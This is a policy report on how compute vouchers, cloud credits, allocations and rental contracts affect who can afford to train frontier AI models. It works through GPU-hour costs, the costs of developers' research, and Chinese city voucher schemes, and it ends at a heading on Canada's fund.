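# Compute vouchers and cloud rental subsidies: their effect on who can train frontier AI models

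## How AI developers rent computing power and how governments subsidise it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which many organisations that work with AI rent rather than own. They usually rent by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Governments in several countries pay part of the rent for start-ups, universities and favoured national companies, and cloud companies voluntarily give away rental time. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) says policymakers use such subsidies widely, and models a subsidy as cutting a firm's compute costs by a proportion x.

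Real subsidies differ in ways that a single x doesn't capture. Governments that fund them usually want to know which, if any, change who can train a frontier model, and these differences matter for that question. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at its release. A training run is the continuous job that produces a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. About 10^26 FLOP is a reasonable benchmark for a frontier run, though some frontier models have needed less.

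### Who rents chips to whom

The biggest providers of rented computing power are the general-purpose cloud companies Amazon (through its subsidiary AWS), Microsoft and Google. A group of younger companies, known as neoclouds, rents out little except GPUs. Built In's *AI’s Insatiable Compute Demand Has Sparked a Neocloud Gold Rush* defines them as "cloud startups built to handle AI workloads". CoreWeave is the best documented neocloud because it is publicly traded and has to publish its accounts. It ran 43 data centres at the end of 2025, and its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told shareholders in its *2025 Annual Report* that nine of the ten leading model providers relied on its cloud.

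Cloud companies also rent computing power themselves. Microsoft's spending on neoclouds has reportedly passed $60 billion, according to Built In, so a start-up looking for chips may have to bid against a company it might otherwise have rented from.

Governments and universities own public supercomputers and mostly award time on them instead of selling it. Some are large enough for serious training. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the training of Apertus, a Swiss language model, was scaled to 4,096 GPUs on the Alps supercomputer.

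### What a rental contract promises

A rental contract sets a price but does not always guarantee that the chips will be available. People often confuse price with availability.

On-demand rental is the simplest form. Customers can start and stop a machine whenever they like and pay only for the time it runs, which AWS bills by the second (*Amazon EC2 billing and purchasing options*). They pay the full list price for this flexibility and have no guarantee of supply. Google Cloud rates the availability of on-demand machines as "best-effort", so customers may get none when chips are scarce. In August 2026, CoreWeave's CEO, Michael Intrator, described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*).

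Spot rental is cheap because the provider is renting out idle chips and can take them back at short notice. Google Cloud advertises discounts of up to 91%. AWS gives customers two minutes' notice, according to its *Spot Instance interruption notices*. That is workable for a job that saves its progress often and can restart anywhere, but probably not for a website serving customers.

Customers who reserve computing power give up flexibility in return for a lower price, guaranteed supply, or both. An AWS Savings Plan, for instance, lowers the price for customers who commit to spending a steady amount per hour for one or three years, but AWS directs those who need guaranteed machines to a separate product. For clusters (many chips with fast links between them), AWS sells reservations, called blocks, for set dates. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* limits each block to 64 machines and each organisation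 to 256 machines across all its blocks on any one date. A block must start within eight weeks of purchase and cannot be cancelled. AWS says that 64 machines hold 512 GPUs and that a block can last up to six months. When it launched the product, AWS announced that customers pay the full price at the time of purchase.

Customers have to negotiate anything much larger or longer. Those who want a Google Cloud cluster for more than 90 days must go through an account team, and CoreWeave normally sells capacity through multi-year contracts. Its customers buy a fixed amount on "take-or-pay" terms, so they owe the money whether or not they use the chips. According to CoreWeave, these contracts ran for about five years on average at the end of 2025. By November 2026 the company had about $132.5 billion of contracted business still to deliver, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168%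 as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). A small firm with a voucher therefore enters a market where other customers have already signed for much of the capacity, including some that does not exist yet.

### Total chip-hours and chips held at once

Training depends partly on how many chips a developer can use together at once, which a subsidy's size in GPU-hours does not show.

A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split it across many and run many copies of the split model in parallel. At each step, every copy processes its own share of the data and computes a gradient, the adjustment to the weights that its share implies. The chips then exchange and combine their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. The next step cannot begin until every chip has finished. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an operational study of a cluster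 of 504 GPUs, reports that one slow machine stalls the entire job. The cluster's operators kept three of its 63 machines idle as spares, so about 5% of the hardware was unused even when nothing had failed.

Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora*. They also explain why the links between chips matter as much as the chips. GPUs exchange data at hundreds of gigabytes per second inside one machine, and at tens of gigabytes per second between machines in a good cluster. A home internet connection manages a few hundred megabits per second, thousands of times less than the links inside a machine. Even with equipment far better than a home connection, the Apertus engineers found that communication between chips held them back more than the chips'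 speed.

Those 54 days on 16,384 chips come to about 21 million GPU-hours. A developer with less money would need 4.7 years to collect the same total on a single AWS block of 512 GPUs, renewed repeatedly. At AWS's self-service limit of 256 machines, or 2,048 GPUs, it would take 14 months, on the generous assumption that the separate blocks would work as one cluster. Both runs would exceed the limit of about nine months beyond which, according to the research group Epoch AI, a training run no longer makes economic sense. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a developer who starts later on better hardware can overtake one who started early on a few chips.

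Researchers are trying to get round this by training models over the internet. Epoch AI calculated in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek v3 this way would take about 5,000 years with naive methods and a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Compressing the data and synchronising less often greatly reduces that time. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) on 500 billion tokens, or fragments of text, over 40 days. They used 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer GPUs, and reached 63% of the efficiency of a conventional cluster. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run used about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The frontier yardstick is nearly four thousand times larger. Epoch AI judged such training technically feasible at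 frontier scale but doubted that its organisers would gather enough chips this decade.

Developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that a large training run does not need one enormous site. This does not show that thirty small firms, each with a voucher, could do the same, because those data centres are large clusters under one company's control, with dedicated links between them.

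Inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, is much easier to spread across separate machines. One user's request does not depend on another's, so a firm can serve customers from machines in different cities. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, takes a small fraction of the original compute and often fits on a handful of machines. Google Cloud divides its products roughly along these lines, with "general" GPUs for small-scale inference, development and smaller training jobs, and "clustered" GPUs for large training and large-scale inference. A very big model needs several linked machines to answer even one request. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the scored results, can also use separate machines to generate the attempts. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained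 its INTELLECT-2 model this way, the scattered machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the weights, according to Epoch AI.

### The instruments

Compute subsidies differ in who pays, who chooses the provider, whether the recipient gets money or machine time, and whether the scheme adds chips to the total supply or only helps someone rent existing ones.

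A compute voucher is a public entitlement that pays part of a firm's bill for rented compute. The government can pay its share in advance or reimburse the firm afterwards, and this report treats the two separately because the difference matters. A cloud credit is a balance that the holder can spend only on one provider's services, and it is usually a gift from that provider. A compute allocation gives the recipient chip time, rather than money, on a named machine or with a named provider. With a publicly tendered price list, a government invites providers to bid, fixes the resulting hourly rates, and lets eligible users rent at those rates, sometimes with a further publicly funded discount. An offtake commitment is a promise to buy future capacity, which a company can show to lenders before it builds the data centre.

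| Instrument | Who pays | Who chooses the provider | Money or machine time | Adds capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher, paid in advance | Government pays a share, the firm the rest | Usually the firm, perhaps from an approved list | Money, for compute only | Not directly |
| Voucher, by reimbursement | The firm pays everything, then government repays a share | Usually the firm | Money, after the event | Not directly |
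| Cloud credit | Usually the provider, in forgone revenue | The issuer of the credit | A balance with one provider | No |
| Compute allocation | The owner or funder of the machine | The awarding body | Machine time | No, unless the funder buys new chips for it |
| Tendered price list | The firm, at the listed rate; government may add a share | Government picks the list, the firm picks from it | A lower price | Only if bidders install chips to win |
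| Offtake commitment | Whoever makes the promise | Whoever makes the promise | A promise to buy machine time | Yes, if it gets a project financed |

The first three are demand-side subsidies, which help the users of compute, and the allocation and the price list usually are too. An offtake commitment belongs with supply-side programmes, which use public money, guarantees or procurement to add data centres or chips.

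### One firm with a bill of $1 million

A hypothetical firm with $1 million to spend on rented chips this year could buy 250,000 GPU-hours at an illustrative price of $4 each. That would keep about 29 chips running all year, or 347 for a month. It would also cover a cluster the size of the one used to train Llama 3 for about 15 hours, if a provider would rent one out for so short a time.

If a government issues an AI developer a voucher in advance for half of a $1 million computing bill, the developer needs $500,000 of its own. The government pays its half to the provider as the invoices fall due.

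A reimbursement at the same rate also leaves the firm paying $500,000 in the end, but it has to find the whole $1 million first. Suppose the provider bills monthly and the government settles each quarter's claim three months after the quarter ends. By the middle of the year, the firm is covering $250,000 of the government's share. If it paid up front for a reserved block, it is covering the government's full $500,000, and borrowing that for six months at 12% a year costs $30,000, which reduces the effective subsidy from 50% to 47%. This is a nuisance for a profitable company, but a start-up with four months of cash may be unable to use the offer. Under the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, Canada's industry department, for example, a firm chooses its own provider, must have a compute contract in place before it signs the funding agreement, and can claim only for bills it has already paid.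 Interest is not an eligible cost.

A cloud credit of $500,000 has the same face value and spares the firm the wait, as long as the firm is happy with that provider. If a rival is cheaper, or the firm's software already runs elsewhere, the credit is worth less to it. Restrictions on use can reduce the value further. For example, according to *Compute Engine instances provisioning models*, Google Cloud's free-tier credits do not cover spot machines. A firm whose work tolerated interruption, and that could get the maximum 91% spot discount, would pay $90,000 for hours that cost $1 million on demand. It would do better to buy spot hours without a credit than to spend a $500,000 credit on on-demand hours.

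An allocation of 125,000 GPU-hours also halves the bill, without any cash changing hands, provided that the hours are available when the firm needs them and its software runs on that machine. In exchange for the inconvenience, the firm may get to use many chips at once. The awarding body can decide whether to provide the same award as 14 chips for a year or 4,096 chips for 30 hours. A cash subsidy for half of a market bill gives the firm no such claim on a cluster.

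If a public tender lowers the listed rate from $4 to $3, the bill falls to $750,000. If the government then pays 40% of that, $450,000 remains. These sums assume that providers keep their prices the same when the subsidy arrives, but in a tight market they may raise them.

An offtake commitment helps a cloud company borrow to build capacity, but it doesn't lower a developer's bill this year. CoreWeave finances most of its building with debt supported by take-or-pay contracts, so the contracts customers sign today help fund chips that are installed later. In one private case, Nvidia, which makes the chips and owns shares in CoreWeave, agreed to buy whatever capacity CoreWeave's customers leave unused through 2032, a deal worth $6.3 billion according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). A government could make a similar commitment, but our invented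 firm would benefit only when the data centre opened, either because there were more chips to rent or because the government handed out its share of the capacity as allocations.

A firm that wants to train a frontier model faces a different difficulty. It needs thousands of linked chips for months, and the provider will probably want a contract lasting several years with a customer who can pay throughout. If the contract runs for five years, a voucher covering half of the first year's bill makes that year cheaper but does little to persuade the provider, or the provider's bank, that the firm can pay for the other four.

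## What it costs to train a frontier model

To train a frontier model, a developer has to pay for the final run, which produces the released model, and for the months of experiments used to design that run. It also has to hold enough linked chips at the same time to finish the run before the result is out of date. Quoted costs often cover only the final run, which is the smallest of these commitments.

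### Converting operations into dollars

Developers measure runs in FLOP, but providers charge by the GPU-hour. To compare a subsidy with a training run, we need to convert one into the other:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second in ideal conditions. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Multiplying the result by the hourly rent gives the cost in dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), researchers at Epoch AI, use the same formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to work out what developers spend.

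Nvidia's H100, a common unit for comparing AI hardware, peaks at about 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, it does about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 70 million GPU-hours, or about 32,500 chips running for 90 days. At a rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour, near the top of the $1.50 to $3.00 range that Denain and Wu assume, the run costs about $192 million.

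The formula can also be used to estimate training compute from GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, the 21 million GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3 405B come to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or a third of the yardstick.

The $192 million depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest alone, except where it says otherwise.

| Assumption for a run of 10^26 FLOP | GPU-hours | Chips for 90 days | Cost |
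|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 40% utilisation, $2.74 an hour | 70 million | 32,500 | $192 million |
| Utilisation of 15% | 187 million | 86,700 | $513 million |
| Rent of $1.50 | 70 million | 32,500 | $105 million |
| Rent of $4 | 70 million | 32,500 | $281 million |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 1,513 trillion operations a second | 46 million | 21,300 | $126 million |
| A chip twice as fast at twice the rent | 35 million | 16,300 | $192 million |
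| One fifth of the operations in reinforcement learning, at 10% utilisation | 112 million | 52,000 | $308 million |

Utilisation makes the most difference, and 40% is fairly optimistic. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Their range is for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips.

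Reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently, because the model spends most of that stage generating attempts at problems. Denain and Wu assume 5–20% utilisation for it in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix, so the true figure is uncertain. Even at 10%, a stage with a fifth of the operations takes half of the GPU-hours (last row of the table). Two runs with the same FLOP count can therefore differ greatly in cost.

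A faster chip reduces the number of GPU-hours a training run needs, but it lowers the cost only if its rent rises by less than its speed. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that an H100 is about three times as good as its predecessor, the A100, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On A100s, the 10^26 run would take about 210 million GPU-hours. If a government promises a firm a number of GPU-hours without naming the chip, the amount of computing it has promised could therefore vary by a factor of three or more.

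According to the same article, OpenAI seems to have trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. That is 54 to 60 million A100-hours, or roughly 20 million H100-hours, which would cost around $50 million at $2.74 per H100-hour.

These are rental prices for the chips alone. They exclude staff, data and failed runs that have to be restarted. A developer that owns its chips pays no rental margin but has to buy the hardware and bear the risk that it sits idle.

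### The research that comes before the final run

Denain and Wu had unusually good data for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending on computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They compared a year of each company's spending with the models it released over a year starting one quarter later, because a firm pays for research some months before the release. They estimated the FLOP behind each model and converted it to dollars. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and rental prices, because they were uncertain about both.

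MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute over one year, an estimated 22.6% of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3% of it on final runs. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $0.5 billion, or 9.6%, went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to small-scale experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

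MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million in total, and Z.ai's about $27 million. If the same percentages applied to a developer whose only final run in a year was the $192 million run described above, its research compute for that year would cost between $850 million and $2 billion.

The percentages are shares of spending. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs and so use chips less efficiently. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a large part of it comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million.

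A developer behind the frontier should need fewer experiments than the leaders. It can read what they publish, hear rumours about the rest, train on text generated by their models, and study those models for clues to how they were built. Just knowing that something is possible also saves it money, because it can better choose which line of research to fund. If followers save in this way, final training runs should take a larger share of their research compute.

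MiniMax's 22.6% fits the argument about followers. So does Anthropic's disclosure, cited by Denain and Wu, that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models to train on. Z.ai's 12.3% doesn't fit, since it is close to OpenAI's share. And when Denain and Wu excluded the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share fell to about 12%. They consider that a lower bound because they could not exclude the research that went into Hailuo. The argument seems plausible, but three companies are too few to show how much a follower saves.

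Following the frontier is expensive for a company with few customers. According to company accounts collected by Epoch AI, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, when its revenue was $53 million. Z.ai spent $183 million in the first half of that year on revenue of $27 million, so investors were in effect paying for both companies' research. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, though Epoch AI relied on press reports for this and calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative.

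Between July and September 2026, Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has been roughly tripling each year. Anthropic's $40 billion includes the cost of answering customers' requests, which was about 40% of its compute bill in 2025. At the same split, research would take about $24 billion a year, but the split may well have shifted as Anthropic gained customers.

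Research spending can rise even when final training runs shrink. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, while its spending on research compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The size of the final runs alone would therefore have given the false impression that competing with OpenAI was becoming cheaper.

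### How many chips a run needs at once

A developer could get 70 million GPU-hours from 32,500 chips in 90 days, 16,300 chips in six months, or about 10,700 chips in the nine months that Epoch AI treats as the limit. With 2,048 GPUs, AWS's self-service maximum, the training would take almost four years.

The training run's 32,500 chips would be about 0.16% of the world's AI chips and between 1% and 2% of those OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI put the world's stock at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s and estimated that OpenAI was using 10–15% of it, or some 2 to 3 million.

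A newcomer, though, could have to commit to spending far more than the run itself costs. If it had to sign for five years, the average length of a CoreWeave contract, 32,500 H100s at $2.74 an hour would cost it about $3.9 billion. Large developers can sign such contracts because they can use the chips after the run for the next round of experiments or to serve customers. A firm that wants to train one model and has few customers would pay for another four and three-quarter years of chips it may not need. It could try to sublet them at the market price at the time.

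The largest developers hold many more chips than the yardstick requires. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The chips were from Nvidia's newer Grace Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, mentioned plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online (PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*), so OpenAI's next cluster may be much bigger.

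Not long before, a run of this size looked like a bad use of chips even for OpenAI. When the company had about 500,000 GPUs, Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. By the formula above, that run would take almost five months on 200,000 H100s. He said that tying up around half of the company's chips for months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for its customers and experiments. He was probably right at the time, but OpenAI's total supply then grew several times over, so a run of nearly the same size no longer displaced its other work. A developer that rents only enough chips for its final run has none left for customers or experiments.

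### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

GPT-6 Astra had the largest known training run, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026. xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, used an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about half as much. On H100s, Astra's run would have taken about 660 million GPU-hours and cost $1.8 billion at $2.74 per GPU-hour. It would have lasted nine months on 100,000 H100s. Blackwell chips are considerably faster, so Epoch's estimate is at least consistent with the number of chips that OpenAI announced.

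Anthropic has reached the frontier with much less compute. Its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute Claude models used. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases the models used "considerably less", and reports that the company later confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

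In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions that used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26. The safest reading is that a developer can build some frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this is true of its best models.

An older disclosure is consistent with this. In early 2025, Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train (note reproduced in Willison, 2025). At the baseline prices used here, $20 million to $50 million buys between 1 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic also said its future models would be much bigger.

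Kaplan's correction should make us more cautious about published estimates in general. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. The list of the largest runs therefore includes only those that someone could estimate. To find models that might have passed 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked for ones that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest models known to have passed it. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a high score is poor evidence of a large run if the developer gets more capability out of each operation than its rivals.

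This makes it hard to define "frontier" by FLOP alone. A threshold of 10^26 excludes most of the Claude models of 2026, some of which were at the frontier by any reasonable test of ability. Lowering it to 10^25 would include the original GPT-4 and Inflection-2, which both exceeded that level in 2023 but are now far behind. No fixed threshold separates the two groups, and any threshold goes out of date, because the compute used for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 while the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling.

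FLOPs are also less uniform than they look. An 8-bit operation and a 16-bit operation each count as one FLOP, although the 8-bit operation takes less chip time. Training techniques also differ in how much capability they add for the same compute. Epoch AI gives reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems at length, as the most relevant example. A developer that moves compute from pre-training to reasoning training could end up with a better model and a lower FLOP count.

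These problems matter less for regulators than for the designers of subsidies. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using a compute threshold to pick out models for further scrutiny, such as evaluations and risk assessments, and updating it and adding other metrics over time. If the threshold flags a model by mistake, the result is an unnecessary evaluation. A government that wants to know whether its subsidy has produced a frontier developer has to compare the resulting model's capabilities with those of the best models released at the same time. It can still use the 10^26 yardstick to estimate how big a cluster it would have to provide for a run on the scale of the larger developers' runs.

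Anthropic's figures are also not evidence that reaching the frontier has become cheap. A final run just under 10^26 FLOP costs $192 million at the baseline prices, about 0.5% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Its researchers could use smaller runs because they had first found better ways to train, which took experiments. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

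An estimate from 2024 had the cost of the largest training runs growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. It is still useful as a history of the years up to then, when developers mostly made better models by making bigger ones. But it is out of date as a guide to what it costs to train a frontier model now, because frontier developers' final runs differ in size by a factor of ten or more, and their total compute spending has grown faster than the estimate's rate.

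### What a given budget buys

The same conversion shows how large a run a developer could pay for with a given budget. At 40% utilisation and $2.74 an hour, each dollar buys about 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP. The range in the table runs from 15% utilisation at $3.00 an hour to 35% at $1.50, the least and most favourable of Denain and Wu's assumptions.

A developer with $200,000 could train a model about four times the size of the 8.6-billion-parameter one trained over the internet on volunteers' machines. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent about $30 million on a year of final training runs. That sum would buy a sixtieth of GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute, and even $200 million would buy only a ninth.

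The table assumes that the developer spends its whole budget on the final run and that a provider will rent it the whole cluster. If $200 million also had to cover experiments, and the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, as final runs did at OpenAI and MiniMax, the final run would shrink to between 1 × 10^25 and 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Budget | GPU-hours | H100s for 90 days | Size of run (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
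|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 million | 73,000 | 34 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^22 to 1.7 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
| $4 million | 1.5 million | 680 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^23 to 3.3 × 10^24 | 2% |
| $30 million | 11 million | 5,100 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 5.3 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25 | 16% |
| $200 million | 73 million | 33,800 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^26 | 104% |

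## Vouchers spread over many firms in China and Canada

The two smallest budgets in that table are close to what public voucher schemes offer. A typical Chinese city voucher in 2024 was worth about $0.2 million. Canada's national fund supports projects of up to C$5 million (US$3.6 million at an assumed rate of US$0.72 to the Canadian dollar). Both countries divide the money among many firms.

### City vouchers in China

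According to press reports in 2024, a typical voucher was worth between $140,000 and $280,000. Cities offered vouchers while the large internet platforms, which both use chips and rent them out, were keeping scarce chips for themselves. The vouchers did not oblige the platforms to rent any out. At the baseline price of $2.74 an hour, $280,000 buys about 102,000 H100-hours, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Nearly 700 firms would have to pool vouchers of that size to pay for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

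In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, which the city valued at $83.6 million. The Chinese policy document, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Measures to Further Expand the Application of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets two ceilings. The city pays up to 30% of a firm's rent, and the city and the firm's district can together pay up to 100% for at most one year, with preference for young and small firms. The city's English summary, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), gives only the 30% ceiling. Press reports have given the rate as 80%, which a particular firm could receive, but the policy does not set that rate.

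A start-up with a rent bill of 10 million yuan might therefore end up paying 7 million or nothing, depending largely on its district.

The measures cap many other subsidies in yuan but set no such cap on the 30% compute voucher, so on paper one developer could claim a large part of the budget. To claim the full 600 million yuan, a developer would have to rent 2 billion yuan (about $279 million) of compute, which at baseline prices buys 1.45 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have to pay the other $195 million itself, and a company able to do that is not the young, small firm the city wants to favour.

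Other cities have similar schemes. Shenzhen has announced one worth 500 million yuan a year. Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, raised its annual voucher total in the Hangzhou government's *Measures to Support the High-Quality Development of the Whole AI Industry Chain* (2024). Wenzhou, in the same province, offers each recipient much less. Under the Wenzhou government's *Measures to Accelerate AI Innovation and Development* (2025), the city's districts generally pay up to 30% of the bill for domestically controlled computing and 10% for other computing, and no recipient can get more than 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) a year. Companies, universities and research institutes can all claim.

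Wenzhou also encourages banks to offer "compute loans", with a credit limit that depends on the length and value of the borrower's compute contract. A loan could help a firm more than the voucher does, because the firm can use it to make monthly payments to its provider, but the firm still has to convince the bank to lend.

The highest cap in these documents is again in Shanghai. The commission's *Measures to Further Promote "AI + Manufacturing"* (2026) offer up to 40 million yuan ($5.9 million, as converted by Yicai Global, 2026) to firms that rent computing power for industrial models and agents. The city's market regulator had earlier encouraged districts to pay up to 30% of digital advertising firms' compute rent, to a maximum of 20 million yuan a year per firm, in its *Measures to Support AI in the Advertising Industry* (2025). Both caps are generous for vouchers, but each scheme is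 for using AI in a particular industry, so a developer of general-purpose models would have to present its work as industry-specific to qualify.

### How Shanghai pays and checks claims

Shanghai's voucher works mostly as a reimbursement. The commission's *Notice on Organising 2026 Applications for "Mosu Shencheng" Subsidies* (2026) requires a firm that applies for itself to submit an auditor's report on rent it has already paid, with supporting contracts and bank records. The commission planned four rounds of applications for the year and opened the first on 8 May. The notice's sample audit covers rent from January to March, so a firm that paid its bill in early January would have waited four months before it could apply.

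Applying is easier for some firms. A compute provider can apply on behalf of its customers through a city platform that allocates computing capacity. In "AI towns", which are clusters with subsidised premises, the operating company can apply on behalf of its tenants. The 2025 measures also offer eligible firms there compute vouchers of up to 1 million yuan, if possible without an application. For tenants of the city's large-model incubator, the operator writes a letter recommending what percentage of the rent the city should pay.

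The commission's rules are meant to prevent several kinds of abuse. Firms can claim only for chips, not for storage, networking or security services. They also cannot have an ownership link to the provider, because a company could then rent from its own affiliate at an inflated price and collect the subsidy on the difference. Applicants must declare that no other city-level money has paid for the same costs and that they will use everything they rent for their own models, which rules out resale. If inspectors later find a breach, the firm has to return the money. The commission also tells firms that it has authorised no agents and charges no fees, and asks them to report anyone who demands payment in its name.

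Firms must support their claims with computer logs showing when each job started and finished, to the second, and how many chips it used. Reviewers can ask to see any entry. These logs make it harder for firms to leave rented chips idle or pass them to someone else, though a determined firm could still run pointless jobs. The precautions show what officials worry about but are poor evidence of how often it happens. The announced budgets also don't show how much firms have claimed.

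The sample log included with the forms gives some idea of the scale officials had in mind. In it, a firm rents 128 A800s for 90 days and has jobs running 88% of the time (a different measure from the 40% utilisation in the FLOP formula). The A800 is a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If three A100-class chips do the work of one H100, the whole rental equals about 92,000 H100-hours, or 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the range of the 2024 vouchers.

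One job in the sample trains a 9-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens. The slightly smaller model trained over the internet on volunteers' machines used 500 billion, which suggests that this job is further training of an existing model. The example is invented, and real applicants may have done much more, but officials evidently considered such a job a normal use of the money.

### Vouchers for using existing models

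Chinese governments now also subsidise firms that use models without training any. A model voucher pays part of a firm's bill for using an existing model. The firm can install the model privately or reach it through an API, which lets its software send requests to the model. Shanghai's 2025 measures set aside 300 million yuan for these vouchers, which cover up to half of a contract, to a maximum of 5 million yuan.

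Beijing E-Town, a high-tech development zone in the capital, has made such vouchers much easier to use. In July 2026 it opened a platform where local firms can get up to 65% off the price of model services, on top of a bulk discount, according to Beijing E-Town (2026). The platform checks the firm's credit record automatically and deducts the subsidy as the firm uses a model, so the firm doesn't have to pay the full price and wait to be reimbursed. E-Town was still working on its compute voucher, which it promised to speed up.

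This is probably the more useful subsidy for most businesses. A firm that wants to inspect factory parts or answer customers' questions can use a model whose developer has already paid for the training, so even a small voucher pays for a lot of work. But the firm doesn't get a cluster or any experience of training a large model, so it comes no closer to being able to build a frontier model.

The sellers of models might benefit more. Shanghai's sample audit for model vouchers lists products from MiniMax and from SenseTime, another Chinese developer. If firms claimed the whole 300 million yuan at the 50% rate, they would buy 600 million yuan of model services, or about $84 million. MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 was $53 million. Some of the subsidised purchases would have happened anyway, and the developers would spend part of the income on answering the extra requests.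 Still, a developer with more customers can more easily sign a long contract for a training cluster. If model vouchers affect who can train large models, they most likely do so by strengthening companies that already have one to sell.

Shanghai still offers compute vouchers. Its 2025 budget for them was twice as large as for model vouchers, and its 2026 cap for industrial users was eight times as high. It is hard to judge whether either kind of voucher has changed what local firms achieve. Fan, in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*, reports that Infinigence AI grew from seven people to more than 200 in two years at a government-backed cluster in the city. Its chief executive, Xia Lixue, credited proximity more than individual subsidies. This is one successful company's account of itself, but Xia had little reason to play down the subsidies.

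### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

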